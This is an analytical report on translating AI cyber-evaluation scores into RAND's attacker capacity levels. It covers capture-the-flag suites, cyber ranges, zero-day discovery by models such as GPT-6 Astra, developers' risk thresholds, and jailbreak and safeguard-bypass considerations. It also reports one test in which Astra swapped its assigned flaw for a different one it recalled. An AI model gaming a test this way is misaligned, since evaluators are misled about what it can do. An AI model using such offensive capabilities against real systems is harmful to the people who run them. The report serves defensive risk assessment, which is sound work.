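# Translating AI cyber evaluation results into attacker capacity levels

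## The five attacker levels and the tests set beside them

Government institutes and AI companies give AI models hacking tests to measure how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. People who plan defences decide which attackers a system has to withstand, from a lone amateur to a state intelligence service, and choose protection to match. Translating evaluation results into attacker capacity levels means turning a test score into a statement about attackers, so that when a model passes a hard hacking test, defenders know which attackers to plan for.

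The question came up again in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two OpenAI models that broke into the hardest simulated network the institute had built. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now. To follow this advice, an organisation still has to work out which attackers it is preparing for.

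AI companies have the same difficulty. Most publish a safety framework, which names the capabilities that would lead the company to take extra precautions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among experts at the forum's member companies, lists the step from test performance to risk as an open question. Company frameworks also focus on what AI does for low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a scale that fills this gap by covering the full range of attackers.

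### What an operational capacity level measures

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* for AI companies that want to prevent theft of their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They defined five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, to classify possible thieves. Each definition compares an attack operation with an imagined team.

| Level and RAND's title | People | Expertise | Duration | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Prior access and state resources |
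|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: Amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | None |
| OC2: Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, already in place | None |
| OC3: Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, already in place | None for outside groups; insiders have significant access but far less money and expertise |
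| OC4: Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience across several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | The same professions, at a standard years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, with decades of development behind it | Access that took decades to develop, plus the state resources of OC4 |

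An operation belongs at a level if it is roughly comparable to the team in the table, or less capable. AI can be placed on the scale only because the definition doesn't require an actual team. One person with good enough software could in principle run an operation comparable to that of ten experienced professionals, which would count as OC3.

The scale rates operations, so the same attacker can appear at several levels. An experienced hacker's completely untargeted attacks are OC1 operations. A capable hacker group working on a low-priority target is at OC2, and a world-renowned criminal group giving a target its full attention is at OC3. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The titles in the table are illustrations, and where a title conflicts with a definition, Nevo and colleagues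 follow the definition.

Each level includes the capacities of all the levels below it. The levels are thresholds on a continuum, so an operation can fall between two of them, and they are not evenly spaced. From OC1 to OC2, the budget grows tenfold but the team stays at one person. From OC2 to OC3, the team grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. From OC3 to OC4, both grow tenfold, and from OC4 to OC5, the team grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. Anyone claiming that AI moves an attacker up a level therefore needs to say which level the attacker started from.

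OC3 groups a ten-person criminal syndicate with a disgruntled employee because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. A hacking test can measure the skill and labour a syndicate relies on, but not the employee's advantage of already being inside the organisation.

The last two columns of the table cause a similar problem at the higher levels. A model's test score may serve as a proxy for people, expertise and time, and its running costs can be compared with a budget, but no test measures legal cover or decades of accumulated access. The budget column also leaves out what a state spent beforehand. Nevo and colleagues describe an analyst who prices an attack on the Chrome browser at $500,000, the cost of buying or developing the tools for it. A state that already owns such tools and uses them many times pays far less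 for each additional attack.

### How RAND built the scale

The report draws on a review of published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were six government national security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two insider threat specialists. Nevo and colleagues consulted these experts when drawing up the five levels. The head counts and budgets in the levels are round powers of ten, not measurements of real teams.

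They then listed the ways in which an attacker could get closer to the weights. An attack vector is one such way, for example exploiting an unpatched flaw or bribing an employee. The list has 38, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing the primary security system (3)
- AI-specific attacks (5)
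- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, such as extortion (5)

The team listed a vector if they found evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world. Without such evidence, they listed it if most of the experts who commented on it called it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public. Each vector is a single technique, and an actual operation combines several.

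The report gives a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for every vector at every level. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Eight of the 38 rows show the range.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
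| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large stock of zero-days to draw on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading data from a device's physical emissions, for example) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
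| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In RAND's table, only ten of the 38 vectors score above 1 at OC1, while all of them do at OC5, where twenty reach the top score. Nine vectors (eight according to the report's text) score 1 at each of the three lower levels and higher at OC4 or OC5. Four of those nine are physical, such as an armed break-in, and two are human intelligence work. So hacking tests don't measure most of what separates states from other attackers in the table, and a model could do very well on such tests without giving a criminal group those capacities.

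### What a feasibility score assumes

The scores came from several rounds of consultation in which experts first gave estimates, then corrected a tentative table, and finally debated it at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or in words. The published scores are therefore what the report calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an arithmetic average. Nevo and colleagues set aside an expert's opinion that an attack was infeasible for a level if documented cases showed otherwise.

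A score describes one operation against one target, an average technology company with only the security mechanisms that are available everywhere. If the attack vector is defeating a particular defence, the company is assumed to have that defence too. A score of 4 for a syndicate exploiting zero-days is therefore not an estimate of the syndicate's chances against a bank or ministry with much better protection.

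Because the score covers a single operation, it understates the danger from many operations together. If each of *n* independent operations succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Twenty amateurs with a 10% chance each, which is a score of 1, together have about an 88% chance. Real attempts are seldom independent, since many rely on the same flaw and fail together when someone fixes it, so the true figure would usually be lower. AI that only increased the number of OC1 operations would still raise the risk to a defender without changing any score.

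The experts had in mind whichever attacker at a given level is best at the attack in question. At OC3, that may be an industrial espionage group for bribery and a hacker group for malicious code. A note under RAND's table instead refers to an arbitrary actor from the level, which would give lower numbers. The most capable actor is the safer reading because the experts were shown that definition.

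"Success" means that the attack directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps must follow. Breaking into a random company device with no useful permissions does not count. The probability of success depends on whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether he is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. A test of an AI model addresses only the second condition, so a defender who reads a high test score as a high feasibility score is assuming that the other two are met.

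Finally, the scores describe feasibility in 2024. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks as liable to change very rapidly, but did not mark finding zero-days. Less than two years later, the Frontier Model Forum found that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits (an exploit is the working code or procedure that turns a flaw into access) as a major threshold for its models. The scores in the zero-day row are probably among the first to have become outdated.

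### Where the experts agreed

Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied little on ordinary digital attacks but a great deal on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Side channels and large stocks of zero-days were among the most disputed vectors. Most experts agreed that nobody could be very sure about the AI-specific attacks.

Experts agree less about the upper levels than the lower ones because much of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who estimates from detected operations alone will therefore rate states too low, and outsiders have little to check their guesses against. This makes a claim that a model brings an operation up to OC5 harder to assess than the same claim about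 OC2 or OC3, whose capabilities are fairly settled, because even the experts describe OC5 in different ways.

### From attacker levels to defences

RAND pairs the attacker scale with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 operations, and RAND words the matching claims more cautiously at higher levels. It says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of standard good practice, such as multifactor authentication and prompt software updates. SL3 adds strict limits on who can access the model weights, partly to limit the threat from insiders.

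Under the rule that links the two scales, a defence against an attack vector first appears at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that vector. Individual zero-days score 1 at OC1 and 2 at OC2, so defences against them begin at SL2. If AI tools raised an amateur's chance of finding and using a zero-day above 20%, the rule would move those defences down to SL1, the level meant for organisations with the least to spend. Nevo and colleagues did not apply the rule mechanically but adjusted the levels through further rounds of expert comment, and they present the levels as benchmarks, not a compliance standard.

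RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the five attacker-level definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research know-how, with a revised list of 44 attack vectors.

### Four kinds of test

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of test, each relevant to a different part of RAND's scale. Evaluators did not design these tests around its levels.

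A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", which makes scoring unambiguous. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* sorts these tasks into four grades of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The grades resemble the expertise column of RAND's table, but they describe tasks, and a person's expertise includes knowing which task to attempt. A CTF also tests one skill at a time. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, explains that such tests are useful for isolating a capability, such as disabling a firewall or exploiting a cryptographic weakness, but that a real operation has to chain many capabilities together.

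Cyber ranges are meant to test the chaining. A range is a simulated computer network in which the model must work through many steps to reach a goal. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute had moved on from adapting public CTFs because they lacked realism and complexity and represented a defender's monitoring poorly.

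Ranges vary considerably. AISI acknowledged that its early ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The newer Zero Energy range has stronger security controls and, as AISI noted, no deliberately planted route to compromise. In the early ranges, the attacker also starts with a foothold in the network, whereas RAND's OC1, OC2 and outside OC3 teams start with no access to the organisation.

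Vulnerability-finding tests measure whether a model can discover flaws in software that people use. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* has models look for flaws in real mobile devices, databases, hosted services and networks with their normal protections in place. The testers plant no flaws and give no hints about where to look or how to attack. Of the four kinds of test, this one comes closest to matching a single row of RAND's table, the one for finding and exploiting individual zero-days. It doesn't measure whether a flaw would give an intruder access to anything valuable.

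Studies of people using AI measure uplift, which is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than without it. They usually give comparable people the same tasks, let only some of them use a model, and compare the results. The other three kinds of test generally have the model work alone, so they don't directly measure how much it helps an attacker of known skill. Studies with people are the most direct evidence on whether someone at OC1 can do the work of someone at OC2 with AI.

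### Tokens, scaffolds and safeguards

Three features of the test set-up can change the result even when the model stays the same, and every later comparison with RAND's levels depends on them.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. Testers cap the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt, and this token budget largely determines what the attempt costs. The caps vary widely. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, roughly 1.9 million words, to keep results on short tasks comparable across models, and up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges. AISI says the lower cap understates what models can do. An attacker can use as many tokens as they can pay for.

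A scaffold is the software that connects a model to tools, memory and a machine so that it can run commands and act on the results. Without one, a model can only produce text. AISI runs its tests, from basic CTFs to elaborate ranges, on its own software, Inspect Cyber, which lets researchers vary a test's instructions or permitted actions. The institute deliberately uses a simple scaffold for its comparisons over time, and stronger ones would raise the scores. A test result therefore reflects the model together with its scaffold and budget. A well-funded group could improve on the scaffold and budget used in the test, and an amateur might not match them.

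Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that limit misuse of a publicly available model. Testers often switch them off to find out what the model can do, as AISI did for Zero Energy. The result describes what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing the safeguards or using a copy without them. It gives no evidence of how many attackers at each level are in a position to do so.

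## Choosing which claim to make

A test result can lead to three different claims about attackers, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- The autonomy claim: a model acting alone matches an operation at level *n*.
- The uplift claim: an attacker at level *n* who has the model can do what used to take an attacker at level *n* + 1.
- The vector claim: one named attack vector has become more feasible for attackers at level *n*.

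RAND's feasibility table shows how much the claims differ in scope. A vector claim changes one cell, while an uplift claim replaces a whole column with the one to its right. An autonomy claim is that software does all the work of the attacker team named at the head of a column, with no person supplying what the software lacks.

Let *S*(*n*, *v*) be the chance that an attacker at level *n* succeeds with attack vector *v*, and let *S*′(*n*, *v*) be the same attacker's chance with the model. A vector claim means *S*′(*n*, *v*) > *S*(*n*, *v*) for one vector. An uplift claim means *S*′(*n*, *v*) ≥ *S*(*n* + 1, *v*) for every vector.

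Anyone making an uplift claim should name the attack vectors that the model helps with. Hardly any uplift claim could be true across all 38 of RAND's attack vectors. For example, RAND scores bribery at 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, and a hacking tool doesn't narrow that gap. But a single operation uses only some of the vectors, so the claim can still hold for operations that use only the ones the model helps with.

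### The evidence each claim needs

A vector claim needs success rates for attackers at the named level, both before the model and with it. RAND's scores give a rough estimate of the first rate for 2024. The second rate has to come from attempts that fit the level's time and budget, against targets with their normal protections. The difference between the two rates also has to be large enough to change the score.

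Supporting an uplift claim requires a trial with three groups of people: some with a model, some at the same level without one, and some at the next level up without one. Comparing only the first two groups measures the gain but doesn't show whether it is enough to reach the next level. Suppose lone professionals at OC2 succeed in 3 of 20 attempts without a model and 12 of 20 with one, while OC3 teams without a model succeed in 16 of 20. The model has helped the professionals a great deal, but they still fall short of OC3.

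The attacker must also be able to get the model and pay for it. An OC2 attacker's $10,000 has to cover the cost of running the model as well as all other expenses. Safeguards can also limit what the attacker can do with the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

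To support the autonomy claim, a model would have to complete a whole operation without a person correcting it, starting from a goal and no inside access, against defenders who respond. Cyber ranges come closest to testing this, but even a perfect score on one can leave the claim unproven. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI's Zero Energy range had no security team watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

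An autonomy claim at a given level implies an uplift claim for any weaker attacker who can obtain the model, pay for it and supply what it needs to run. The reverse does not hold, because a person who gains from a model may still choose the target, rent the servers and step in when the model gets stuck.

### What a zero-day result supports

GPT-6 Astra's results on real software support a vector claim but do not settle the autonomy claim. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top "Elite" grade. During the evaluation, it discovered several zero-days. One, in a widely deployed open-source database system, let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it.

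This is evidence for RAND's row on individual zero-days. Astra needed only an objective, so an amateur who could run it without safeguards would have a much better chance of success than RAND's experts assumed in 2024.

The solved challenges are not equally good evidence, though. The database flaw fits RAND's definition of success far better than two other flaws that Astra found. One let Astra break into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines code from a web page, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. The other let a phone app alter text messages that it had permission only to read.

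The FrontierCyber results don't establish whether Astra could run an operation, because each challenge gave it a particular system to attack and a goal that the testers could verify. An OC3 team has to choose its own way in, maintain its attack infrastructure and stay unnoticed, possibly for months. Staying unnoticed seems to be a weak point for Astra. It averaged 52% on Irregular's separate evasion tasks, almost the same as Sol's 51%, while the average in vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% to 100%.

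Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of Irregular's 10 multi-stage attack scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure matters more for an attacker who can fail and try again, and the second for one who would lose the target after a single alarm.

### Turning a list of components into one level

Autonomy and uplift claims both refer to a level, which RAND defines as a list of components, from people to prior access. An attacker using AI may match OC4 on one component and OC2 on another, and RAND's definitions don't specify how to combine these into an overall level.

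One rule is that the weakest component decides. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the levels reached on each component, the overall level is

*L* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ).

The other rule lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. The overall level is then a weighted average, rounded down:

*L* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, with weights that add up to 1.

In a hypothetical example, two criminals run many copies of a model. Prior access is left out because outside groups have none at OC1, OC2 or OC3.

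| Component | What the pair has | Level |
|---|---|---|
| People | Copies of a model that do the work of 100 people | 4 |
| Expertise | Equal to experienced security professionals | 3 |
| Duration | Several months | 3 |
| Budget | $1 million | 3 |
| Infrastructure | Personal equipment only | 2 |

The weakest-component rule puts the pair at OC2. With equal weights, the average is (4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 5 = 3, so the compensating rule puts the pair at OC3. A defender who follows RAND's pairing of OC and SL levels would plan for SL2 under the first rule and SL3 under the second.

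The average is sensitive to the estimate of how much work the copies do. If they did the work of ten people instead of a hundred, the average would fall to 2.8, and rounding down would give OC2. Averaging also treats RAND's unevenly spaced levels as equal steps.

The right rule depends on whether the attacker can turn one component into another. Labour and time are fairly interchangeable, since more copies of a model can finish sooner if the work divides into parts. Money can buy servers. If the pair could spend some of its $1 million on major attack infrastructure and still have enough time and money for the attack, the last entry would rise to 3 and both rules would give OC3. But nobody can buy decades of accumulated access in a few months, and extra labour does not replace a state's legal cover. It therefore makes sense to convert what can be converted first, then use the weakest remaining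 component to set the level.

The rules also give different results when evidence is missing. If nobody knows what infrastructure the pair has, the weakest-component rule allows anything from OC1 to OC3. The average lies between 2.8 and 3.6, which seems more precise only because the four known entries outweigh the unknown one. Hacking tests usually leave several entries blank, so an evaluator who averages can arrive at a level that looks precise but has little evidence behind it. But defenders who rely on the weakest-component rule will have prepared for too low a level if the attacker finds a way round the weak component.

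### Developers' thresholds read as claims

AI companies make the same kinds of claims when they set thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Most describe some form of significant help for people with limited expertise or automation of complete attacks. The table shows which claim each threshold resembles.

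| Developer and threshold | What the model does | Attacker named | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | None | Autonomy or vector |
| OpenAI, Critical, first condition | Without human intervention, finds and develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in the real world | None | Vector |
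| OpenAI, Critical, second condition | Given only a broad goal, can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | None | Autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None | Uplift |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance with new zero-day exploit chains, complex malware or large, hard-to-detect intrusions | None | Uplift or autonomy |
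| Amazon | Helps the attacker, beyond what public tools offer, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge | Vector |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automates the complete compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice | None | Autonomy |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a low-skilled attacker to find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables an expert to attack hardened targets with novel strategies | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | Vector or uplift |

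A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level by meeting either condition. OpenAI's wording for that level was the same in September 2026.

Of these entries, only Amazon's and Microsoft's specify a type of attacker. Amazon's moderately skilled actor would fall around OC1 or OC2, while Microsoft's Critical threshold, unusually, covers experts with ample resources. DeepMind's threshold concerns uplift but doesn't specify who receives it. The same extra harm could come from thousands of amateurs or from one state service, and a defender would prepare differently for each.

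### The evidence for OpenAI's Critical ratings

GPT-5.6 Sol, released before GPT-6 Astra, stayed at the High level. OpenAI found that the model could discover vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits, but could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

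OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, sets out the evidence, some of which comes from automated tests. One of these tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, along with the patches that fixed them. It measures how far the model gets towards running its own code. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

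OpenAI warned that this score may be too high, because the flaws could have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained control of the engine far more often than Sol, using far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks.

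Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of its flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten of the challenges and Sol solved one. On a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%.

The most relevant evidence for the rating came from longer attacks on hardened versions of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to give Astra ideas or direct its research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (AI agents working under it). After 29 hours, it had a working chain of exploits against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual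 protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. In the kernel test, it took less than 12 hours to produce an exploit that raises a local user's privileges.

Irregular's outside test is harder to reconcile with the rating, since it recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But the conditions differed, as Irregular gave the model no access to the public internet, and the two organisations may define "hardened" differently.

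OpenAI's summary of the rating closely follows the first condition, about zero-days, and most of the evidence concerns exploits. That evidence strongly supports the claim that Astra can work without guidance. It is weaker on the requirement for "many" hardened systems, because the expert-led attacks covered two targets and Irregular's wider set included products with some protections switched off. The rating is well supported as a vector claim, but it does not establish that Astra can carry out a whole operation.

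OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold, and lists as a highlight that OpenAI's evaluations found them to be the company's most capable released models for cybersecurity.

Outside evidence followed on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its Zero Energy results. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models can find and exploit a path through a company network on their own. This test is more relevant to the second condition, about complete attacks, than the exploit tests are. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

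### Why no threshold equals an operational capacity level

An operational capacity (OC) level specifies the attacker's resources, while a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical specifies what the model can do and how well protected the target is. Critical sets no budget, duration or number of people, so a model that needed $10 million of computing for every exploit could meet its first condition and still be useless to anyone below OC4.

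The weakest-component rule would place a Critical model well below OC4, because the exploit tests measure none of OC4's other components, such as state resources. The model does look like an OC4 attacker on one row of RAND's feasibility scores, because producing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems resembles having a large stock of zero-days, which RAND rates as likely to succeed only from OC4 upwards.

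Two models can also be Critical for different reasons, since either condition is enough. One might write excellent exploits but struggle to move through a network, while another moves through networks easily but discovers few new flaws. They would help different attackers with different parts of an operation.

The meaning of "hardened" varies as well. The Frontier Model Forum found limited consensus on what counts as security best practice, and companies must still judge for themselves how much uplift is "significant". RAND assumes only ordinary protection in its scores, so even a precise result against hardened software would not translate directly into a score.

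A rating also doesn't determine who can use the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of GPT-6 Astra for authorised security testing, and initially limited access to selected security customers. A criminal without access can't benefit from a Critical model unless he steals its weights, which would let him bypass OpenAI's access checks.

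### Describing the attacker before the test

Many of these difficulties arise because evaluators leave the attacker undefined. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators should describe the attacker before they run a test. This approach is modeled on pre-analysis plans in medicine and economics, in which researchers commit to a method before they see results. An evaluator who fixes the level, the components and the combining rule in advance cannot pick the combination that makes a result look most alarming or most reassuring.

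Zhang proposes six attributes, each divided into tiers:

- technical sophistication
- prior domain knowledge
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Zhang's attributes overlap heavily with RAND's components. The main differences are that Zhang splits expertise into technical skill and knowledge of the field, and has no separate attribute for prior access or state resources. The split is useful for AI evaluation because a model may supply knowledge to someone who lacks the skill to apply it. For attackers at OC4 and OC5, an evaluator would have to add attributes for prior access and state resources.

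The taxonomy also covers biological and other weapons, and Zhang designed it mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove filters and train away refusals, and the developer cannot recall the weights. An uplift claim about such a model depends only on whether attackers can run it and use it well, not on whether they can get past a company's account checks.

The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises companies to state their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools, resources and intentions, and to specify which vulnerabilities are in scope. It recommends that they write scenarios naming the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and consider linking each scenario to particular tests. Because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the forum recommends judging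 several kinds of evidence together.

The forum leaves open whether uplift should mean a large gain for one attacker or small gains across a population of novices. RAND's single-operation scores capture only the gain for one attacker. An evaluator worried about gains across a population also has to state how many attackers are likely to use the model.

A vector claim that follows this advice might read: "One broadly capable professional with several weeks, $10,000 and personal equipment, who can run this model without safeguards, has a 40–60% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day against an average technology company." The 40–60% range is invented, but RAND's 2024 score for the same attacker without the model corresponds to 20–40%. A tester can use a claim in this form to decide whom to recruit, how much the recruit may spend and what result would prove the claim wrong.

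## Reading scores on single hacking tasks

A vector claim needs a success rate, and capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are a simple way to get one. AISI has a suite of nearly a hundred CTFs and has published scores for many leading models. The scores are easy to misread because a model that solves tasks labelled "expert" can seem to be an expert.

### What AISI's tiers mean for people

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines the suite's four tiers by the skill and experience a person would need to complete a task. A later AISI post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the tiers in more detail. For that comparison, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could include older models.

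| Tier | Person who could typically solve the task | Tasks among the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

The tasks cover vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI built the advanced tasks with the security companies Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

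The years of experience are approximate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts apprentices at less than one year, while the later post puts them at one to three. AISI has timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. A tier is therefore a judgement about who could solve a task rather than a pass rate measured among people with that much experience.

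The tiers don't match RAND's levels either. Someone with three to ten years' experience could be the lone professional at OC2 or a member of an OC3 team.

### The scores in 2026

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later, the best ones completed half. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but in April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. That figure is an average over five attempts per task, each with up to 50 million tokens.

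OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar score. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives it 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Mythos Preview has two published scores, 73% and 68.6%, most likely because AISI used different sets of tasks. Digital Watch attributes the lower score to expert tasks in an "advanced suite", a label that AISI's April post doesn't use for the higher score. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, but that version performed better than the first, so it would not explain the lower score.

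The gap is also small for a test of this size. All four percentages in the GPT-5.5 comparison match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which is consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If so, a model that went from always failing one task to always solving it would raise its score by almost five percentage points. The same change on one of the eight expert tasks in the 70-task set would raise the expert score by 12.5 points.

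It is safest to compare models only on the same set of tasks. On the shared set, GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview, though by only three attempts out of 105 if the guess about the set-up is right. Comparing Mythos Preview's 73% on one set with GPT-5.5's 71.4% on the other would put Mythos Preview ahead instead.

Models then came close to the top of the scale. AISI had six tasks that it expected to take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of only 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with the cap in place.

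These perfect scores are surprising given the scores of about 70% on expert tasks. Either the advanced suite contains tasks that the other set lacks, or the models fail mainly on expert tasks that take people less time. The second explanation is plausible because AISI has found that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

When models solve nearly every task in a suite, it no longer measures how much better the next model is. AISI has since built harder tests, including simulated networks such as Zero Energy.

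### Kimi K3 and partial credit

Partial credit can also make a score misleading. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development using 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24%.

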